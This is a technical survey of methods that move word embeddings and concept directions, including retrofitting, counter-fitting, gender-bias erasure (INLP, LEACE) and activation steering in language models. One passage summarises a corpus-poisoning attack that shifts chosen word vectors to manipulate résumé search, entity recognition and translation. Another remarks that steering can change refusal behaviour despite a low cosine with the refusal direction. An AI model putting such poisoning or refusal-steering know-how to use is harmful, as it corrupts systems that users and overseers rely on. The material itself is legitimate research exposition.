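Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, moved vectors after training, with the help of a list of related words. Each word should end up near the words it is paired with, but also stay near its original position. If q̂_i is the original vector of word i and q_i the new one, *retrofitting* minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[\alpha_i \lVert q_i - \hat{q}_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j:(i,j) \in E} \beta_{ij} \lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2 \Big]$$

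where E is the list of pairs, and α and β set the strength of the two pulls. The method repeatedly replaces each listed word's vector with a weighted average:

$$q_i = \frac{\alpha_i \hat{q}_i + \sum_j \beta_{ij} q_j}{\alpha_i + \sum_j \beta_{ij}}$$

Faruqui and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 1 divided by the word's number of partners. Each update puts the word's vector halfway between its original vector and the average of its partners' current vectors. Suppose "jailed" starts at 0 on a line, "imprisoned" starts at 3, and neither has another partner. Repeating the update brings them to 1 and 2, a third of their original distance apart. Ten rounds were enough in practice and took about five seconds for 100,000 words.

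The pairs came from several sources. A paraphrase database links two words if they share a translation in another language. WordNet supplied synonyms and, in a second version, also broader and narrower terms. FrameNet links words that evoke the same type of situation. For skip-gram vectors, the scores were:

| Pairs used | Agreement with similarity ratings | Synonym questions | Word-form analogies | Sentiment of film reviews |
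|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 85.3 | 73.9 | 81.2 |
| Paraphrases | 73.2 | 96.0 | 71.6 | 82.1 |
| WordNet synonyms | 68.5 | 94.6 | 60.3 | 81.9 |
| WordNet, all links | 70.3 | 94.6 | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| FrameNet | 64.6 | 86.6 | 66.6 | 81.7 |

Scores on the synonym questions, such as which of four words is closest to "rug", rose by about 10 points with most lists. This task is close to what the method directly optimises. The sentiment classifier, which used the vectors for a different task, gained less than a point here and at most 1.6 points with any of the four embeddings in the study.

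Scores on analogies such as walking/walked fell by up to 13.6 points. Faruqui and colleagues attribute this to adding information about meaning to vectors for a grammatical task. The scores probably fell because the test relies on the step from "walking" to "walked" matching the step for other verbs, while retrofitting moves each word towards its own synonyms. This is an off-target effect, because nobody meant to change how the vectors represent tense.

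Retrofitting with FrameNet also lowered the vectors' agreement with similarity ratings. For example, FrameNet links "push" with "growth" because both can describe a change of position on a scale. Retrofitting represents every link by moving the two words closer, so it pulls loosely associated words together just as it does synonyms.

### Pushing opposites apart

Opposites often lie close together, and retrofitting has no means of separating them. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, added a push. Let v be the original vectors, v′ the new ones, d one minus the cosine similarity, and τ(x) the larger of x and 0. *Counter-fitting* minimises

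$$\sum_{(u,w) \in A} \tau\big(1 - d(v'_u, v'_w)\big) + \sum_{(u,w) \in S} d(v'_u, v'_w) + \sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \tau\big(d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\big)$$

The first sum pushes antonyms apart only until they are at a right angle, so "cheap" doesn't end up pointing the opposite way from "expensive". The second sum pulls synonyms together. The third penalises moving word i further from its original neighbours N(i), the words whose cosine with it was at least 0.8, but doesn't penalise moving them closer.

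Mrkšić and colleagues pushed apart 12,802 pairs of antonyms and pulled together 31,828 pairs of synonyms. Before this, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". "East" lost "west" as a close neighbour, but also "north" and "south", and kept "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The researchers expected this kind of trade-off, because vectors tuned for similarity of meaning are not necessarily better at showing which words are related.

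They tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning alone. GloVe's rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 for retrofitting. Pushing antonyms apart contributed more than pulling synonyms together, since WordNet's antonyms alone raised the correlation to 0.52 and the paraphrase database's synonyms alone raised it to 0.46.

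Words that weren't on the lists moved too. Mrkšić and colleagues looked at 17 pairs that another set of vectors, Paragram, had ranked badly wrong. Counter-fitting fixed eight of them, and five of those eight, including "cat" and "lion", were on neither list. These five improved as an unintended side effect, because other words pulled theirs along.

The researchers then tried the vectors in a program that tracks what a user wants during a conversation, such as a cheap restaurant that serves Indian food. The program could only recognise exact words, so they gave it a dictionary that listed every word with a vector near that of "cheap" as a synonym for "cheap". They also treated different values of the same category, such as "Chinese" and "Indian", as antonyms, which pushed their vectors apart. These words aren't opposites in the ordinary sense, but confusing them would lead the program to book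 the wrong restaurant.

| Dictionary | Restaurants | Tourist information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 60.5 |
| GloVe | 72.5 | 60.9 |
| GloVe, counter-fitted | 73.4 | 62.8 |
| Paragram | 73.2 | 61.5 |
| Paragram, counter-fitted | 73.5 | 61.9 |

Moving the vectors improved results in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. For restaurants, most of the gain came from simply having a dictionary. So a large improvement on a similarity test came with a small improvement in practice, even in a program that looks up words by how close their vectors are.

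### Moving a word by changing the text

Training places words according to the contexts in which they occur, so changing the training text should move them. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) traced biases in an embedding to their sources in the training text. In *Humpty Dumpty* (2020), Schuster, Schuster and colleagues showed that someone who can alter part of the text can move a chosen word towards some words and away from others.

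Two words can be close because they often occur together, like "polar" and "bear", or because they occur in the same contexts, like "terrible" and "horrible", which hardly ever occur together. Schuster and colleagues derived expressions for both kinds of closeness from co-occurrence counts, and found that changing the values of these expressions predictably changed the distances in the trained embedding. This is causal evidence for the distributional account, which until then rested largely on correlations and mathematical arguments. The finding also fits the loop of months described earlier, because months that never occur together can still share other contexts.

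Moving the vectors changed the output of three kinds of system that used them. A search engine for résumés ranked a particular résumé first. The engine expands a query with words whose vectors are close to those of the words the user typed, so moving vectors directly affects its results. A program for finding names in text missed certain companies, or found them more reliably. A translation program matched an invented word with an English word of the attacker's choice. The inputs were ordinary, so the changes came from the vectors.

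### Taking gender out of "nurse"

The most thorough tests of moving words concern gender. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that word2vec vectors trained on Google News completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". On the axis between "she" and "he", the occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". Positions on this axis had a rank correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are.

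To find a more reliable axis, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences within ten pairs, such as she/he and daughter/son, and calculated the direction along which these differences vary most, a vector g of length 1. They then *neutralised* every word that shouldn't have a gender by subtracting its vector's projection onto g, with the same formula as in the removal tests for probes, and rescaling the result to length 1.

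The last step, *equalising*, makes gendered pairs symmetrical. For a pair such as grandmother and grandfather, let ν be the average of their two vectors with the projection onto g removed. The new vectors are

$$\nu + \sqrt{1 - \lVert \nu \rVert^2}\; g \quad\text{and}\quad \nu - \sqrt{1 - \lVert \nu \rVert^2}\; g$$

A neutralised word such as "babysit" is at a right angle to g, so it has the same dot product with "grandmother" and "grandfather" and is equally close to both. But the method also removes other differences between the two words. For example, "grandfather" can be used as a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and "grandmother" can't be used that way, but the new vectors no longer reflect this.

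Bolukbasi and colleagues used word vectors to generate 150 analogies for she/he, and asked ten people to judge each. Changing the vectors reduced the share that most judges considered stereotyped from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points.

The absence of damage is less surprising given how little the words moved. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with g was 0.08, and removing a component that small turns a vector by less than 5 degrees. Suppose two words have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, and both have a cosine of 0.3 with g, nearly four times the average. Neutralising them makes both exactly neutral between "he" and "she", but only lowers their cosine with each other to (0.6 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09), or 0.56.

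The team called this problem indirect bias. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure 67% of its similarity to "softball" came from gender. Neutralising moved "receptionist" down the list of occupations closest to "softball". But they had no ground truth for how much of a similarity like this should remain. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean towards "he", but they would be similar even without stereotypes.

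### A score for association

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017, measured bias without choosing an axis. They adapted a psychological test that times how quickly people associate, say, female names with words about family. In their version, the Word Embedding Association Test or *WEAT*, cosine similarity replaces reaction time. A and B are two sets of attribute words, such as family and career words. The association of a word w is

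$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as female and male names. Its statistic S is the total association of the words in X minus the total for the words in Y.

If "Amy" has an average cosine of 0.3 with family words and 0.2 with career words, and "John" has 0.2 and 0.3, their associations are 0.1 and −0.1, and the pair contributes 0.2 to S. A permutation test, like the earlier one for water and temperature, shuffles the target words between X and Y to check whether S could be due to chance. Researchers compare results using an effect size, which is the difference between the two sets' average associations divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all the target words.

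Embeddings trained on ordinary web text reproduced a range of biases known from the psychological test. However, the score depends on which words are in the lists and how common they are. Because it is computed only from cosines, it also does not show why words are close.

### The neighbours remember

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked what remained after neutralising. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and used a standard algorithm to sort the neutralised vectors into two clusters without giving it any labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before neutralising.

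Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 neutralised words labelled with their original gender leaning. It labelled 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before neutralisation. A second method, which trains GloVe vectors to keep gender in a single entry that users can then delete, hid gender even less effectively, with a classifier accuracy of 96.5%.

A word's neighbours explain most of this. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had all moved with it. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of a profession's 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned towards "he". After neutralising, this count still correlated with the profession's own original leaning at 0.61, down from 0.75. On WEAT, the association of female names with family words and male names with career words also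 remained highly significant.

Some of what Gonen and Goldberg recovered may not be gender. The words leaning most towards "she" included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those leaning most towards "he" included "rookie" and "training camp", so an algorithm could separate them by topic, with clothes and babies on one side and sport on the other. Their concern applies either way, because a résumé-screening program that has learned to score some of the words in one cluster highly may also score the rest highly.

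Their result shows that a word's distances from one pair of words determine little about its distances from others. Neutralising made every treated word equidistant from "he" and "she", as its formula specifies. But most of the other distances in the space stayed roughly the same, and they were enough to reconstruct what the researchers had removed.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

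Perhaps one direction was too few. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or *INLP*, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the classifier's direction from all the vectors, trains a new classifier on what is left, and so on until no classifier does better than guessing. On GloVe vectors, ten learned directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 54%, while ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs such as she/he only reduced it to 81%. After 35 rounds, the results were:

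| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Match between two clusters and gender | 100% | 0.3% |
| Correlation of a profession's leaning with its neighbours' | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Correlation with SimLex-999 ratings | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The clusters disappeared, as did the associations that WEAT had detected. But a small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy, and most of the correlation among neighbours remained. Oddly, the nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on these vectors, so one failed attempt to recover a concept is poor evidence that it is gone.

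Later work found that INLP removes more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) got comparable protection against linear classifiers from a single projection, along the line between the two groups' averages. This changed fewer nearest neighbours, but INLP had better WEAT scores. *Shielded Representations* (2023) repeats a criticism that every projection shortens the vectors, so enough projections would leave nothing. It proposes following the gradients of a neural network instead of the direction of a linear classifier.

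Belrose and colleagues replaced the repeated training with a formula in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. If μ is the average vector and Σ the covariance matrix, a vector x becomes

$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (x - \mu)$$

where Σ^{+1/2} whitens the vectors, P keeps only the directions in which the whitened vectors vary together with the concept, and Σ^{1/2} undoes the whitening. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a yes-or-no concept has at most one such direction. Among all edits that consist of a matrix and a constant, this one changes the vectors least, in terms of average squared distance, while achieving its guarantee.

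A variant of the method works on vectors already labeled as having the concept or not. If half the vectors have the concept, it shifts that half in one direction and the other half in the opposite direction until their averages are equal. All the vectors in a half shift by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change.

The guarantee, called *linear guardedness*, is that no linear predictor using the vector can achieve a lower average loss than the best one that ignores it. This holds for any convex loss, including the one normally used to train a probe. Making the averages equal is enough to guarantee this, but it leaves several other questions unanswered.

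Nonlinear predictors may still identify the concept. Suppose that on some axis, half the words with the concept are at −1 and half are at 1, while all the words without it are at 0. Both groups average 0, but you can always tell from a word's distance from 0 whether it has the concept.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still rank words with a concept differently from words without it, even when the two groups have the same average. For example, if the words with the concept score −1, −1 and 2 and all the others score 0, both averages are 0, but a word with the concept ranks below a word without it two times out of three.

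The gap that matters most in practice concerns subgroups. Suppose female nurses and male surgeons are at 1, and male nurses and female surgeons are at −1, with equal numbers of each. Men and women both average 0, so LEACE would leave these vectors unchanged. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can still tell their gender perfectly from the vector. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this problem in 2020 and trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise replaces the overall constraint with one that must hold within each group of the task.

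Erasure can also remove too much. If most nurses in the data are women, a direction for gender partly encodes profession, so erasing it also removes some information about profession. A newer method, SPLINCE, keeps the linear guarantee but also preserves how the vectors vary with the task's label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases of one objective, with only SPLINCE protecting the task's label.

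### Does the task notice?

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on 393,423 short biographies. They trained a linear classifier to predict each person's profession from the final hidden state of the language model BERT. For a given profession, the classifier might recognise women less often than men. INLP reduced the typical size of this gap from 0.18 to 0.10, but it also reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

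They also varied how closely dialect and mood were linked in tweets that a classifier had to sort into happy and sad. The tweets were in African American English or Standard American English. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets, INLP lowered accuracy by one point. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, INLP cut the gap between the groups from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Part of the original accuracy had presumably come from guessing the mood from the dialect, but it's still hard to remove one property and keep another when the two nearly always occur together in the data.

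Moving vectors can change a task's results, at least when the task uses a linear classifier trained on the new vectors. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether the *amount* of movement predicts the amount of change. To reduce bias, they used Attract-Repel, a successor to counter-fitting, to pull "she" towards "analyst" and away from "housekeeper". To increase bias, they did the opposite. They also adjusted bias by removing up to 5% of the training text. Each time, they calculated WEAT, trained a neural network for a task with the vectors held fixed, and measured how its errors differed between groups.

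Across hundreds of models, two languages, two kinds of embedding and two tasks, they found no relationship that held throughout:

- In English coreference, where a program decides which person "she" refers to, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the bias of the task for word2vec. With fastText, which builds words from overlapping pieces, there was none.
- In detecting English hate speech, pulling and pushing the vectors gave a moderate positive correlation for the share of hateful tweets found, while changing the text gave a negative one.
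- In detecting Spanish hate speech, the correlations were mostly absent or negative.

Gonen and Goldberg's result can't fully explain this, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose methods that move many words and checked that the clusters changed. They attribute the one success to a match between the task and the test. The coreference sentences and the WEAT lists are both about careers, so moving "she" towards career words directly helps the program link the two. They suspected that fastText's results came from the pieces its words share, since adjusting one word also affects every other word that contains the same pieces.

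*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) tested the explanation by taking the WEAT word lists from the tasks themselves. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but remained weak or absent for hate speech, so the choice of word lists is only part of the explanation. When WEAT was 0, the coreference program's F1 scores still differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

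Results for language models are just as mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) trained five language models to predict professions from biographies and found that a variant of WEAT tracked bias in the task well, while some other scores didn't. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment in which a score from inside the model had correlated strongly with bias in the task. When the researchers calculated the same score on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), scores still disagree with one another and can improve without any change in behaviour. Citing a survey by Meade and colleagues, the paper adds that a better score sometimes comes with a change in how well the model predicts text, which makes the score harder to interpret.

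Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied only classification tasks, and they cautioned that generating text might be different. They cite Vig and colleagues (2020), who intervened on the parts of a language model as it generated text and found that the embedding layer affected gender bias more than any other layer.

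## What changes when one entity is moved along a concept direction inside a language model?

A language model doesn't look up distances between words to answer a question. If we move a word's vector, the answer can only change by way of the layers that follow, and they may amplify the shift or cancel it out. The basic operation is *steering*, which adds a vector to a hidden state h while the model runs:

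$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat f$$

Here f̂ is a concept direction of length 1, and α sets the size of the shift as a fraction of the length of the hidden state h. If h is at a right angle to f̂, an α of 0.33 turns it by about 18 degrees. A negative α moves h the opposite way, such as towards "ugly" instead of "beautiful". Researchers usually choose α by trial and error, because a very small shift does nothing and a very large one makes the model produce nonsense.

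### Which vectors to move

Suppose we want a model to rate winter as kinder. We can add the direction from "cruel" to "kind" in three places:

- The stored embedding of "winter". The change applies wherever the word occurs and passes through every layer, but it comes before the model has processed any context, and it is simplest when the name is a single token.
- The hidden states at the word's own tokens, in a chosen layer. By then attention has mixed in context, and the name can have several tokens.
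- The hidden states at every token, including those the model generates. Researchers often do this when they want to change a model's general behaviour, such as how readily it refuses requests.

A shift at every token also affects the last position, where the model scores the next token. If δ is the resulting shift in the final hidden state, the score of "kind" rises relative to that of "cruel" by

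$$\delta \cdot (u_{\text{kind}} - u_{\text{cruel}})$$

where the u's are the two output vectors. Nothing in this formula refers to winter. The model could become more likely to answer "kind" for winter, hammers and income tax alike, so the answer would tell us little about winter.

A shift at the tokens for "winter" can reach the last position only through attention, so it's a fairer test of whether the model now represents winter itself as kind. The test isn't perfect, because some attention heads copy the meanings of earlier words, as Feucht and colleagues found, and one of them might copy "kind" to the last position without linking it to winter. Asking about a second, unshifted word in the same prompt would help rule this out.

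### Emptying a beaker

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, although they replaced vectors instead of adding to them. They gave two older language models, BART and T5, short texts that list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions, such as draining one beaker. The models had to continue with a sensible next instruction.

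In both models, an encoder processes the whole text, with attention running in both directions, before a decoder writes the continuation. The hidden states for "the second beaker has 2 green" can therefore reflect an instruction that comes later. Linear probes on a beaker's description recovered its final contents in about 75% of cases, while assuming that nothing had changed was correct in 63%. Probes on a different beaker's description did little better than always guessing the most common contents.

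The researchers then tested whether the models use this information:

1. They wrote two texts with the same beakers. One text empties the first beaker, and the other empties the second.
2. They ran both texts through the encoder.
3. In the result for the first text, they replaced the hidden states of the second beaker's description with those from the other text.
4. They had the decoder write a continuation and checked whether it made sense if both beakers were empty. Pouring from either of them, for instance, would not.

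| Hidden states given to the decoder | Continuations that fit two empty beakers, BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| From the text that empties the first beaker | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| From the text that empties the second beaker | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Mixed | 57.7% | 75.4% |

The models thus often continued as if both beakers were empty, which neither text had described. The replacement also reduced the share of continuations that fit an empty first beaker, from 96% to 87% in BART and from 93% to 87% in T5, although it left that beaker's description unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these were very simple situations with a handful of objects. Replacing whole vectors also doesn't show which part of them mattered.

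Moving an entity along a concept direction can change the model's answer about a specific property. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found directions for numeric properties such as a person's year of birth. The philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902, but increasing shifts along the birth-year direction made a model give 1929, then 1957, then 1968. Changing Popper's relation to a year did not require moving him towards the vector for that year. The shifts could easily change other answers too. People born later generally die later, so a direction for year of birth may also contain some information about year of death.

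### Making winter more beautiful

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people's judgments of different properties are related. In studies of the *semantic differential*, people rate words on scales such as soft/hard and beautiful/ugly. Three dimensions summarize their ratings on dozens of scales with little loss: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

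In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for the same structure in the stored embeddings of three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They used ratings from 1,750 people in the United States, about 24 for each combination of word and scale. They kept 28 scales and the 301 words that are single tokens in the models. To get an axis for each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, scaled each difference vector to length 1, and averaged the results. A word's position on the axis is the cosine between its embedding and the axis.

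These positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The pairs with higher cosines were mostly those on which people's ratings were also correlated, and the cosines and rating correlations had a correlation of 0.76 with each other. We wouldn't expect this match if the axes overlapped only because the model had to fit many features into limited space.

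The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Three components accounted for 40–55% of the variation in the words' positions on the 28 axes. If the axes were unrelated, three components would account for only about 11%. The largest component was evaluation, as in the survey. The third was roughly activity, with "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other. The second didn't match potency very well. It ran from words like "plain" to ones like "spicy" and "fiery", and the researchers called it vibrancy.

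All of this is correlational, so they also moved the words:

1. They asked the model whether it associates "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and began its answer with "I think winter is more". They recorded the probabilities of the two words as the next token and scaled them to add up to 1.
2. They averaged the result over the ten antonym pairs for that scale and over both orders of the two words.
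3. They moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" by 0.35 of its length, restored its original length, and asked again.
4. They repeated this for the other words and axes, moving each word in both directions.

In one example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also makes the model rate it as kinder. We can work out the geometry of this off-target effect. Suppose the embedding of "winter" has length 1 and is at a right angle to both the beauty and kindness axes, which have a cosine of 0.4 with each other. Shifting the embedding by 0.35 along the beauty axis then moves it 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 along the kindness axis and increases its length to √(1 + 0.35²), or about 1.06. Rescaling it to length 1 reduces its projections on the beauty and kindness axes to 0.33 and 0.13.

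Restoring the vector's length also reduces every other projection by about 6%, so even the projection on an axis at a right angle to beauty can change slightly. A cosine of 0.4 is high for these axes. With cosines of 0.1 to 0.3, the shift along the second axis would be 0.035 to 0.105 before the length is restored.

How much the answer changes depends on later layers, but the measured effects roughly matched the geometry. The higher the cosine between two axes, the more a shift along one changed the ratings on the other. In the smallest model, the most closely aligned pairs had average effects of about 10 percentage points, enough to turn an even split between "kind" and "cruel" into 60% for "kind". The effects were smaller in the two larger models but followed the same pattern. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar but somewhat weaker relationships. These are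 averages over many words, so a particular word might not follow the pattern.

### The same test in a middle layer

Researchers usually steer the middle layers of a model rather than its embeddings. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) therefore repeats the study with hidden states, using 360 words, 32 axes and two Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The hidden states come from layer 8 of the small model and layer 40 of the large one, about 30% and 50% of the way through.

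To get a vector for a word, they gave the model four prompts, such as "Tell me about piano", and averaged the hidden states over all tokens and prompts. They built each axis by making vectors for ten pairs of antonyms in the same way and averaging the differences within the pairs. Correlations between the words' positions on the axes and human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to over 0.8, and were slightly higher in the small model.

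Three components now accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the words' positions. Kozlowski and Boutyline also applied the analysis to the axis vectors themselves, which have thousands of entries each, so that the result wouldn't depend on the choice of words. Three components accounted for over 45% of the variation in the small model and over 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% for perpendicular axes. Only the first component, evaluation, closely matched its counterpart in the survey, but together the three components covered much the same space as the survey's three.

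For the steering experiment, they used the formula at the start of this section with α = 0.33. They shifted only the hidden states of the word being rated, which appears in the prompt once in the question and once in the opening of the answer. They then measured how the model's ratings of the word changed on the other 31 axes. The cosine between two axes again predicted the size and direction of the off-target effects. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" is likely to make the model call it soft.

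The off-target effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the effects on the intended axis were also about ten times smaller. The smaller off-target effects therefore don't show that a larger model keeps its concepts better separated. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is harder to steer in general.

The difference may have other causes. By layer 40, attention has had half the model's layers to bring information about the word to the last position, and a later shift at the word's tokens can't change any information already there. The comparison also uses percentage points, which make effects look small when a model is already confident. Many off-target effects in Qwen3 1.7B seemed close to zero for this reason, and they no longer clustered there when the researchers measured them in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% probability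 to 73%, but a 99% probability only to 99.6%.

### Should the axes be at right angles?

If off-target effects depend on the angles between axes, choosing axes at right angles might remove them. Park and colleagues use whitening for this. They shifted LLaMA-2's final hidden state for texts such as "Long live the" from male towards female. The odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed roughly constant. At the largest shift, "queen" was the most likely next word and "king" had dropped out of the top five.

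The separation wasn't complete. In the same example, "Queen" was more likely than "queen" at first but became less likely than it as the shift grew, so the shift must have had some effect on capitalisation. Some axes also overlapped even after whitening. For example, the capitalisation axis wasn't at a right angle to the French-to-German axis, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

Kozlowski and colleagues object that some overlap is part of what the words mean. When they whitened the vectors, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, which would turn a correlation of 0.5 into 0.4. They suggest this happens because people's ratings draw on what the scales have in common, which whitening removes. They also cite a 1986 argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that overlapping representations allow a network to generalise automatically. For instance, a model that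 learns that something is cruel can also treat it as bad without learning this separately.

These findings are compatible. Whitening could reduce off-target effects and also make the axes match human judgments less closely. To compare the two kinds of axis directly, one would have to steer the same model with both, adjust the shifts until the intended effects are equal, and then measure the off-target effects.

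The choice of concepts also matters. Kindness and beauty are separable in Park and colleagues' sense, because a beautiful thing can be cruel, so their directions should be at right angles. But the formula for whitening assumes that a random vocabulary word's value on one concept does little to predict its value on the other. That is plausible for gender and language but seems less so for kindness and beauty, because words of praise will tend to score highly on both. Similarly, toxic text usually has negative sentiment, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives as an example of an overlap that might be inherent.

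Yet a correlation between two properties across words doesn't mean that changing one property of a word *should* change the other. People may rate soft things as kinder on average, but making a pillow softer doesn't make it kinder. The survey compared different words and didn't test whether persuading people that winter is beautiful would also make them rate it as kinder. It might well do so, which psychologists call the halo effect.

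Right angles alone are weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately, as explained in the earlier discussion of whitening. The post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* found right angles even among random, untrained output vectors.

The cosine between two concept axes can predict off-target effects only if the vector that adds a concept is similar to the one that reads it. Let v be the shift that makes a word more beautiful, and let w be the vector with which later layers read kindness, assuming they do so linearly. The off-target effect on kindness is then w · v. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats v and w as different kinds of object because they change differently when we stretch the space. Their product stays the same, as it does for hidden states and output vectors, but the cosine between two shifts generally changes.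 The adding and reading vectors seem to be roughly similar for the scales in the two Kozlowski studies.

### Adding a probe without the side effects

Shifting a concept with a vector trained to read it can itself cause off-target effects. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often train a probe to read a concept and then add the probe's vector to the hidden state. In their example, the text "He is my" might continue with "father" or "friend". Changing the gender should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend".

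An example with two-dimensional output vectors shows what goes wrong. Let "father" be (−1, 1), "mother" (1, 1) and "friend" (0, 0), and let the hidden state be (−2, 0). Softmax gives "father" 87%, "mother" 2% and "friend" 12%. A probe for gender needs only the first entry. Increasing that entry by 2 changes the hidden state to (0, 0), where each word has a probability of 33%. The odds of "mother" against "father" are now even, as intended, but the probability of "friend" has nearly tripled.

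*Dual steering* avoids this by adding the probe's vector β to the average output vector instead, weighted by the probabilities of the tokens:

$$\varphi(h) = \sum_y p(y \mid h)\,u_y, \qquad \varphi(h') = \varphi(h) + t\beta$$

The method then finds the hidden state h′ that produces this new average. In the example, the second entry of the average equals the combined probability of "father" and "mother". Since β is zero in that entry, their combined probability stays at 88%. When "father" and "mother" are equally likely, each has 44% and "friend" still has 12%. The hidden state that gives these probabilities is about (0, 1.3). Simple addition can't reach it because adding β never changes the hidden state's second entry.

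Park, Nief and colleagues proved that dual steering reaches any chosen probe reading with the smallest possible change in output probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). If the concept can vary independently of everything else in the output, dual steering also minimises off-target changes. In Gemma-3-4B, they steered the continuation of a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and" from "maintain" towards "maintains". Simple addition temporarily gave much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while dual steering moved it directly between verb forms.

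The method needs a good probe, and the theory applies only where softmax turns a vector directly into probabilities, as it does with the final hidden state. The theory does not cover the hidden state of "piano" in a middle layer, because many layers still have to process it.

### When the cosine is a poor guide

In the largest of these studies, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that cosines predict off-target effects rather badly. They studied 67 behaviours, such as being concise, showing initiative and refusing requests, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They added difference-of-means vectors at every token of the prompt and the answer, and another language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviours.

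Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant off-target effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. As with the semantic scales, the effects had a simple overall structure. A single pattern, which contrasts elaborate answers with terse ones, accounted for about 64% of their variation.

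The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of five alternative measures explained only 23%. Whitening gave the best predictions for the Gemma models, while the ordinary cosine was best for Qwen2.5-7B. A low cosine with the refusal direction, a common safety check, didn't mean that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

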